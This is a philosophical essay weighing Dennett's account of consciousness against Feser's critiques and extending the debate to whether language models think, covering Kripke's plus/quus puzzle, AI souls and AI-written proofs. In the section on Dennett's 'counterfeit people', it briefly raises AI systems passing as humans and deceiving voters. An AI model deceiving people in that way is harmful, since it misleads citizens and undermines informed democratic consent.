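Dennett borrowed the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's contrast between two pictures of the world. The "manifest image" is the world of everyday life, including colors, people, houses and problems. The "scientific image" is the world of molecules and electrons. Dennett described the manifest image as a collection of user-illusions, comparable to the icons on a computer screen, and counted the self among them. Feser replies that this leaves no one to experience the illusion.

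Dennett's answer was his account of the self as a "center of narrative gravity", a phrase that Prospect recalled in its review of the book. A truck's center of gravity is not one of its parts, but an engineer can use it to predict whether the truck will tip over. Dennett thought of the self as a similar abstraction, the central character in the story that makes sense of what a person says and does. This character does not have to be the user of the illusion. Dennett held that even a bacterium has a manifest image, since it detects and responds to only a few features of its surroundings. The bacterium benefits from this simplification without having a self, and a human organism can use a simplified picture of itself in the same way.

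That answers Feser's objection as he states it, but presumably nothing seems any way to the bacterium, so it is not under an illusion in the ordinary sense, whereas things do seem some way to us. Hart says that only a conscious mind can have an illusion, so nobody can be under the illusion of being conscious. Nagel gives the example of looking at the red stripes of an American flag. As he understands Dennett, the stripes in his visual field are only the object of a belief, as Santa Claus is the object of a child's belief, and neither exists. Nagel is an atheist, and this objection does not draw on Thomism.

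Galen Strawson, a British philosopher who agrees with Dennett about Darwin and religion, pressed it hardest. In 2018 he wrote that if Dennett is right, no one has ever really suffered. Dennett answered that of course consciousness exists, but "it just isn't what most people think it is". He denied only that we are directly acquainted with special properties, qualia, whose essential nature we know just by having them. He compared people who believe in such acquaintance to cancer patients who think they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. Those patients know how it seems to them, but research reveals far more. Feser linked to the exchange in *Around the web* (2018), a post on his blog.

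Dennett had evidence that people misjudge their own experience. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he asked readers to look straight ahead while holding a playing card at the edge of their field of view. Most people expect to see its color at once, but find that they must bring it close to the center before they can tell whether it is red or black.

Strawson replied by quoting Dennett. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no subjective experience. Dennett had written in the same book that "We're all zombies", adding in a footnote that it would be dishonest to quote this out of context, and in 2007 he wrote that "there are no real seemings". Strawson concluded that what Dennett called consciousness is a set of abilities that a zombie would also have.

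The exchange shows that Dennett did not simply deny consciousness, though some of his critics suppose he did. But his comparison with cancer fails, because a tumor can grow for years without being felt and how it feels is only one of its effects, while how a pain feels is what we wanted him to explain. The playing card shows that people can be wrong about how much they see in color, but not that they can be wrong about seeing any color at all. Dennett could reply that our certainty that we see color is one more belief produced by the brain, and no critic can refute him without relying on the first-person authority he rejects. But he is asking people to doubt something they are surer of than they could be of any premise he offers against it.

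### Experience as evidence

Feser finds a second paradox in Dennett's claim that consciousness is a user-illusion. Scientists learn about the world by observing it, and observation is conscious experience. If experience is an illusion, he argues, so are the foundations of the science Dennett relies on. Hart similarly asks why anyone should trust the scientific image, which people reach by reasoning, over the manifest image, which they experience directly at every moment.

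Dennett has the better argument here. A person who drags a file into a folder icon can count on finding it there later, even though the icon does not look like anything inside the computer. Nagel quotes Dennett as saying that the things in the manifest image are "not mere fictions but different versions of what actually exists: real patterns". Feser calls them "convenient fictions", which leaves out the point that the patterns are real. A chemist who reads a thermometer needs to be right that the column has reached the 40 mark, and needs other chemists to get the same reading. The experiment does not depend on whether the red of the liquid is in the glass, in the chemist's mind or nowhere.

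Feser could reply that the chemist must at least be aware of the reading, and that someone to whom nothing really seems any way has no evidence. But this reply repeats the dispute with Strawson and adds no separate problem about science.

### Putting color back into matter

Dennett presented himself as an opponent of Descartes, and wrote of the "Cartesian wound" that separated mind from matter, but Feser calls him "an extreme Cartesian". In Feser's view, Dennett keeps Descartes's purely mathematical conception of matter and rejects the immaterial mind, along with colors, sounds and pains. Feser thinks this makes the gap between appearance and reality even wider than Descartes made it. Hart agrees that Dennett is indebted to Descartes, and notes that Dennett admits to finding no earlier philosopher of mind important to his thinking.

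The label fits what Dennett says about matter, but not what he says about self-knowledge. Descartes thought he could not be wrong about his own conscious states. Dennett spent his career attacking that idea, while Strawson, Nagel and Hart defend some version of it.

Feser proposes returning the qualities to the material world. A ripe tomato would then be red in just the way it looks, even with nobody watching. He says this requires no change to physics, whose account of nature is true but incomplete. Feser (2023) later raised the same issue about a table, asking whether we should call the table we perceive an illusion and only the physicist's table real.

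If color was never missing from matter, nobody has to explain how colorless matter gives rise to it, and Feser does not exaggerate this advantage. But different perceivers see different colors. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that look plain yellow to us, and a color-blind man may see no difference in color between a tomato and its leaves. A defender of real colors must say which perceivers see the true ones, or how an object can have all of them at once. Two paints that reflect different mixtures of light can also look exactly alike, so the color we see does not match any single physical property of the surface. Finally, physicists and physiologists can trace what happens from the tomato to the eye and brain using only light and nerve cells, so Feser must explain what the redness itself contributes.

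Pain is even more difficult, because Feser could not attribute a headache to any object outside the body. Even for color, the proposal places red on the tomato without explaining what it is for someone to see it, which is what Dennett's critics had asked about. Thomists have a theory of perception, in which the senses receive the form of a thing without its matter, but Feser does not present it in the review.

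Feser also says that Dennett "never even considers" putting qualities back into the world. But in *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett treated colors as properties of objects, though of a peculiar kind. He argued that the colors of fruit and flowers evolved together with the eyes of the animals that ate or pollinated them, so we can say what the colors have in common only by mentioning those animals. Dennett had therefore considered where colors belong, though his answer makes color depend on perceivers and so is not the realism Feser wants.

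### The charge of circularity

Feser's last charge is that the book as a whole is "one long circular argument", a play on Darwin's description of *On the Origin of Species* as "one long argument". Dennett writes that many puzzles about consciousness "evaporate once you ask how they could possibly have arisen". Feser says that in practice, whenever Dennett meets something that materialism cannot explain, such as the self, free will or subjective experience, he concludes that it is not real. On Feser's account, Dennett takes materialism to be true because it explains everything about the mind, then uses its truth to rule out whatever it fails to explain.

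Nagel makes much the same complaint. He says Dennett denies what is glaringly obvious because it conflicts with materialism, and borrows Aristotle's phrase to accuse him of "maintaining a thesis at all costs". But Nagel does not adopt Feser's alternative or want to go back to Aristotle's science. He expects science to expand until it can accommodate consciousness, and thinks the theory of evolution may have to include something nonphysical.

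A reviewer for New Humanist defended the book as "strange-loopy", a term from Dennett's collaborator Douglas Hofstadter. According to the reviewer, readers must go through the argument several times, starting with only partial definitions. This fairly describes how people learn a difficult theory, but it gives them no reason to believe the theory once they have learned it.

Dennett gave a better defense, one that isn't circular, in his letter about Strawson, where he treats naturalism as a policy rather than a premise. Someone who watches a magician saw a lady in half should rule out ordinary tricks before considering real magic. Biologists have found ordinary explanations for reproduction, growth and self-repair, which once seemed baffling, so it makes sense to look for an ordinary explanation of consciousness too. He allowed that we might some day have to overthrow existing science to account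 for it.

Dennett also had other arguments against qualia, such as the thought experiment about the surgeon. In *The Fallacy of Unnatural Deceleration?* (2017), the philosopher John Holbo observed that Hart's mockery leaves no room for a mistake that is not obvious. He added in the comments that anyone who wants to know whether Dennett's views are serious has to engage with papers such as *Real Patterns*. That applies to Feser too, who never mentions the paper in his review.

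Feser is right, however, that the policy cannot support everything Dennett concludes from it. A policy of trying ordinary explanations first does not entitle investigators to say that whatever resists those explanations was never there. Dennett also does not say in his letter what failure would persuade him to stop looking for the trick.

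## 2013 to 2026: whether machines think

Dennett compared naturalists to people who look for the trick behind a magic show. Feser uses the same comparison against artificial intelligence. He thinks people who know how a computer works shouldn't take it for a mind, just as people who know how a trick works don't take it for real magic.

Feser has argued this in several places, mostly without discussing Dennett. In 2013 he named Dennett once in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and at the end of that year he criticized him throughout a blog post about a wasp. He aimed a 2019 post on "magical thinking" and a February 2026 reply to an article in *Nature* at anyone who credits computers with intelligence. He doesn't name Dennett in the reply, and he refers readers to chapter 9 of his book *Immortal Souls* (2024) for a more academic treatment. The argument is still relevant to Dennett's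 view that mindless mechanisms can come to understand things by degrees.

### Better output as better mimicry

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, gives the most recent version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers process symbols according to their physical shape (syntax), not their meaning (semantics).
2. Shape and meaning usually go together. People who write "love" are mostly writing about love, so a machine that tracks shapes closely enough can produce text like a person's.
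3. Engineers design AI systems to produce this resemblance by means that require no intelligence in the machine.
4. More data or a better algorithm can only improve the resemblance, because nothing in the machine's basic structure responds to meaning.

The shapes of words are sometimes a poor guide to what a text means. In a 2019 book review quoted by Mind Matters (2019), Feser describes a computer that wrongly classifies a text as a story about betrayal because the word "betrayal" appears in it. Language models now handle most cases like this easily, but Feser says that fixing such mistakes only makes the simulation more convincing.

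The 2019 post on magical thinking starts from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". In the passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Computers Are No Smarter Than Tinkertoys*, Feser agrees that technology could fool people into believing in magic, but denies that this would make it magic, just as the magicians Penn and Teller don't perform real magic, however amazing their act. He adds that computers work because engineers match physical causes to logical relations. For example, engineers can build a switch that passes current only when two wires are both live, and read this as "both statements are true". Someone could build a computer out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, but in his view it would be only sticks moving around without its designers' intentions.

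The analogy takes a good deal for granted. Sleight of hand cannot produce real magic because real magic is, by definition, beyond ordinary causes. Thinking is not beyond ordinary causes by definition, and Dennett's central claim was that it isn't beyond them at all. The engineers' aims also don't settle what they have made. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, the philosopher Brian Cutter imagines scientists who create a dog in the laboratory only so that its ears will flop in a cute way, though the ears would still be for hearing.

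Feser makes another comparison in *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, his review of Kurzweil in First Things. A botanist who models root growth and photosynthesis on a computer has not created a plant, and Feser sees no reason to think that a model of the mind would be any different. A simulated plant makes no sugar, but some simulations do what the original does, as when a simulated calculator gives real answers to sums. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like photosynthesis or arithmetic.

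### The exchange over the Nature article

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They used a common definition of general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, writing for their university, they looked for increasingly demanding evidence. They judged that the best language models could already hold an ordinary conversation and solve PhD-level problems in several fields, but did not credit them with revolutionary scientific discoveries. They also wrote that with other humans "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

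Feser objects that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also argues that it fails to separate intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would fail to separate gold from pyrite. His third objection is that it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and language, rather than describing intelligence itself. He adopts the Thomist account of the intellect, which starts from the power to form abstract concepts.

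Chen and colleagues don't need a perfect definition of general intelligence. People identified gold by comparing it with samples long before they knew any chemistry, and the Nature article similarly starts from clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Feser has a stronger point when he says that behavior alone can't distinguish intelligence from a good enough simulation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in the comments at Daily Nous. In principle, an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every input could pass any typed test, but no one would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concluded that both a system's answers and how it produces them are relevant evidence.

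In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that we already know how language models generate text, and that this explains what they do without appealing to understanding. Unlike Feser, he allowed that a machine might someday be intelligent. But his test may be too strict. Dennett's Martians could explain everything a stockbroker does by tracking particles, but that would not show that the stockbroker understands nothing. Leon Bergen, one of the Nature authors, also told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers know the arithmetic a model performs and how they trained it, but they know much less about what it has learned to do.

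Maudlin and Vannacci both treat the question as one about evidence. Feser says his objection is a conceptual point about the methods of AI, so he isn't offering a rival explanation of the same facts, and no test could answer him. Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, criticize "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", but this complaint doesn't apply to Feser because he has not predicted a failure from which he would need to retreat. Marcus makes a different objection in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, which a broader test might answer.

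### The wasp and degrees of understanding

Dennett agreed with Feser that machines respond only to syntax. Feser (2013), in *Da Ya Think I'm Sphexy?*, discusses this in connection with the Sphex wasp. In a well-known story, the wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it outside and goes in to check that all is well. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and checks again, over and over. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter used the story to illustrate behavior that looks intelligent but isn't. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, calls the anecdote questionable as evidence about insects, and Feser notes that Dennett came to think it oversimplified, but the philosophical point doesn't depend on the story's accuracy.

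In *Elbow Room*, as Feser recounts it, Dennett argued that every purely physical system is a little like the wasp. It can respond only to the shapes of things, so it can never be a perfect "semantic engine", one that responds to meanings. But a complicated enough system can approximate one, and Dennett thought that human beings do. Feser sides with the philosopher Howard Robinson, who replied that syntax alone doesn't produce even imperfect meaning. Feser adds that ketchup never becomes even imperfect blood, no matter how much you pour out. If Dennett answers that it is useful to *interpret* ourselves as responding to meaning, Feser repeats the circularity objection. He says that *Real Patterns* hides the problem without solving it.

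This is hasty, because Dennett held in that paper that the patterns exist whether or not anyone interprets them. The ketchup comparison also assumes that meaning is a separate ingredient. Dennett thought that understanding consists entirely of many abilities, which a system can have to varying degrees. Downes (2014), in *Daniel C. Dennett*, quotes him describing the brain as about 100 billion neurons and saying that "each one of them is dumber than a termite". If neurons like these can add up to someone who understands, Dennett had no reason in principle to say that computer parts never could.

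That makes his comments on language models surprising at first. In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", published in The Atlantic in May 2023, Dennett claimed that AI now lets anybody make fake people who can pass for real online, and that these are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*). He wanted to outlaw making them. In a passage quoted by Wadler (2023), he argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that powerful people, companies and governments could use such systems to control our attention. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that part of his unease came from DigiDan, a project in which Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel worked with a language model trained on his writings.

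Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* points out a tension between Dennett's use of the word "counterfeit" for AIs and his ridicule of the idea of zombies that match people in every observable way. He could answer that the 2023 systems did not match people in every way, and passed for them in text, which shows only a little of what someone can do. But the word is still awkward for him. A perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it, and Dennett could not call a perfect copy of a person counterfeit because of its origin without conceding something to Feser. His warning is easier to defend than the word, because a system that deceives voters is dangerous whether or not it understands what it tells them.

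### Plus and quus

Feser relies heavily on an example from Saul Kripke to argue that human thought differs from what machines do. In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) asks you to imagine that you have never added numbers as high as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", where *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

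| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Your past answers fit both plus and quus. Remembering that you said to yourself "I mean plus" doesn't help, because the sceptic will ask what you meant by "plus". Pointing out that most people have added larger numbers doesn't help either, because there is a limit to the size of the numbers anyone has added, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus beyond that limit.

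A computer that has only ever handled small numbers is in the same position. If it gives 5 for 68 + 57, it has malfunctioned only if its program was for addition. If the program was for quus, 125 would be the malfunction. The programmer could tell us which it was, but then the programmer's intentions would settle the question, not the machine's physical properties. Brains have no programmer, and Feser denies that natural selection could settle which program they run, because for any program that helped our ancestors survive, there is another that would have helped them just as much.

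Several of Feser's readers objected that an engineer could look at the circuits. A machine that checks whether a number has reached 57 needs parts that an adding machine doesn't, so its wiring can rule out possibilities that its past outputs leave open. But circuits need interpreting too. A circuit that gives a high voltage whenever at least one of its two inputs is high computes "or" if high voltage stands for 1, but "and" if high voltage stands for 0. A computer scientist among the readers added that real machines have finite storage. When a 32-bit register adds 1 to 4,294,967,295, the result is 0, so anyone who calls it an adder is already overlooking some of what it does. Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of physical computation can avoid Kripke's criticism, while *Does Kripke’s Argument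 Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* presents it as a deep problem for our understanding of what computers are.

Feser argues that adding cannot be a purely physical process, because physical processes always fit more than one function, but a person who adds is definitely adding. He applies similar reasoning to Kurzweil, who thought some clusters of neurons detect lines and loops, others use these to detect letters, and others recognize the word PEAR. Feser asks whether the last clusters represent pears, the word "pear" or just shapes that look like the word. He thinks more clusters won't settle this, because we can interpret those in different ways too.

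Dennett would accept that physical facts leave meaning partly open, for people as well as machines. He had already made this point with the vending machine in Panama. Feser counts him among the philosophers who saw the problem, and says that the materialists among them must "bite the bullet" and give up determinate thoughts, which Feser finds barely coherent. Dennett could say that people approximate addition well enough for every sum they will ever do, but to say this he needs to mean addition and not quaddition by "addition".

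Kripke's sceptic can also challenge Feser, by asking what makes an immaterial state a thought about plus, just as he can ask it of a brain state. Feser answers that concepts have exact content by nature, but this doesn't explain how they have it. He also says in the 2012 post that an Aristotelian must take seriously the idea that a purpose built into nature fixes which program the brain follows. But if a natural purpose could do that, a bodily process could be definitely addition, and the argument would no longer show that the intellect is immaterial. To keep the argument, Feser has to hold that natural purposes are never exact enough to distinguish plus from quus.

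### Neurons and souls

Neurons do not respond to meanings either. A neuron fires when enough of the right chemicals reach it, whatever the person is thinking about. If a machine can't understand because its parts respond only to physical properties, then neither can a brain. Searle avoided this conclusion by crediting brains with biological powers that programs lack. Feser accepts it, at least for abstract thought, because he holds that no bodily organ does the work of the intellect. His objection to AI therefore depends on the whole case for an immaterial intellect, so it is more than the "simple and straightforward conceptual point" he calls it. Someone who rejects that case can accept everything he says about syntax and still think that machines might understand.

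Cutter argues that even people who believe in souls should not be confident that computers will lack them. He imagines intelligent aliens made of green goo, whose nervous systems work roughly as ours do. Most people who believe in human souls would not dismiss the idea that these aliens have them too. Now suppose an AI system resembles us just as closely in what it does and how it is organized. Anyone who grants souls to the aliens but not to the AI must name something a soul requires that humans and the aliens have and the AI lacks. Cutter thinks we should give at least a middling probability, above about 25 percent, to such systems having souls, but not a much higher one.

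A Thomist would probably answer that the aliens are living things with purposes of their own, whereas a computer is an artifact whose purposes come from its makers. Cutter replies that future AI systems might reproduce, grow and maintain themselves. He also argues that if scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule, it would very plausibly have a soul. If the Aristotelian says that the embryo has stopped being an artifact and become a true natural substance, Cutter asks how we know that this could not happen to an AI.

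Thomists also hold that the soul is the form of a living body and that human beings acquire their concepts through the senses. A language model running in a data center has no body or senses of that kind. Cutter replies that nobody should be very confident in Aristotle's account of living things. This is a reasonable point about confidence, but it will not persuade someone who accepts the account on other grounds.

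None of this helps Dennett, because if God gave a computer a soul, its thinking would depend on the soul, and the program alone would not be enough. Feser could therefore still claim that running a program is not thinking, but he couldn't infer from that alone that no machine thinks. A reader of his 2026 post asked how we know that God would not give a soul to a sophisticated enough robot.

### What machines could never do

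Other readers of the 2026 post asked Feser to name something computers will never do because it requires intelligence. He names no such thing in the post. He says that AI programs often make mistakes that reveal a lack of understanding, but that better programs may stop making them.

Others have been more willing to guess. In *The New Atlantis*, Ari Schulman, who had also reviewed Kurzweil's book, discussed how far he and Feser would concede that AI might get. He expected highly creative work and deep conversation to be among the last things machines mastered, if they ever did. By March 2025, according to Johnson, judges in one Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, Menuge (2025) lists five powers he thinks AI will probably never have, including insight into why a rule of logic is true, noticing that one is in an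 infinite loop, and creativity that goes beyond recombining what already exists. He argues that a model that has learned a valid rule would drop it if retrained on enough bad arguments, while a student who has followed the proof would not.

AI-written mathematics challenges such lists. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine the same products, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts some. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent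 must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

The systems cannot have copied a proof that nobody had written, so neither a look-up table nor simple repetition explains their success. Menuge could say that they recombined known methods, but much of human mathematics does that too. The proofs also expose a weakness in the magic analogy, because a magician only seems to saw a woman in half, while a system that writes out a correct proof has given us a proof.

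Feser can answer that the proof is a string of symbols that means something only to people. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step by its form alone, and hardly anyone thinks that Lean understands mathematics. So a program can check correct reasoning without understanding it. Finding a proof is harder than checking one, because there are too many possible sequences of steps to try them all, so the system needs some way to tell promising ideas from useless ones. Dennett would have counted that ability as a large part of understanding. Feser can call it an excellent imitation, however many theorems the system proves. But if he doesn't accept machines' successes as evidence of understanding, he can't use their mistakes as evidence against it.
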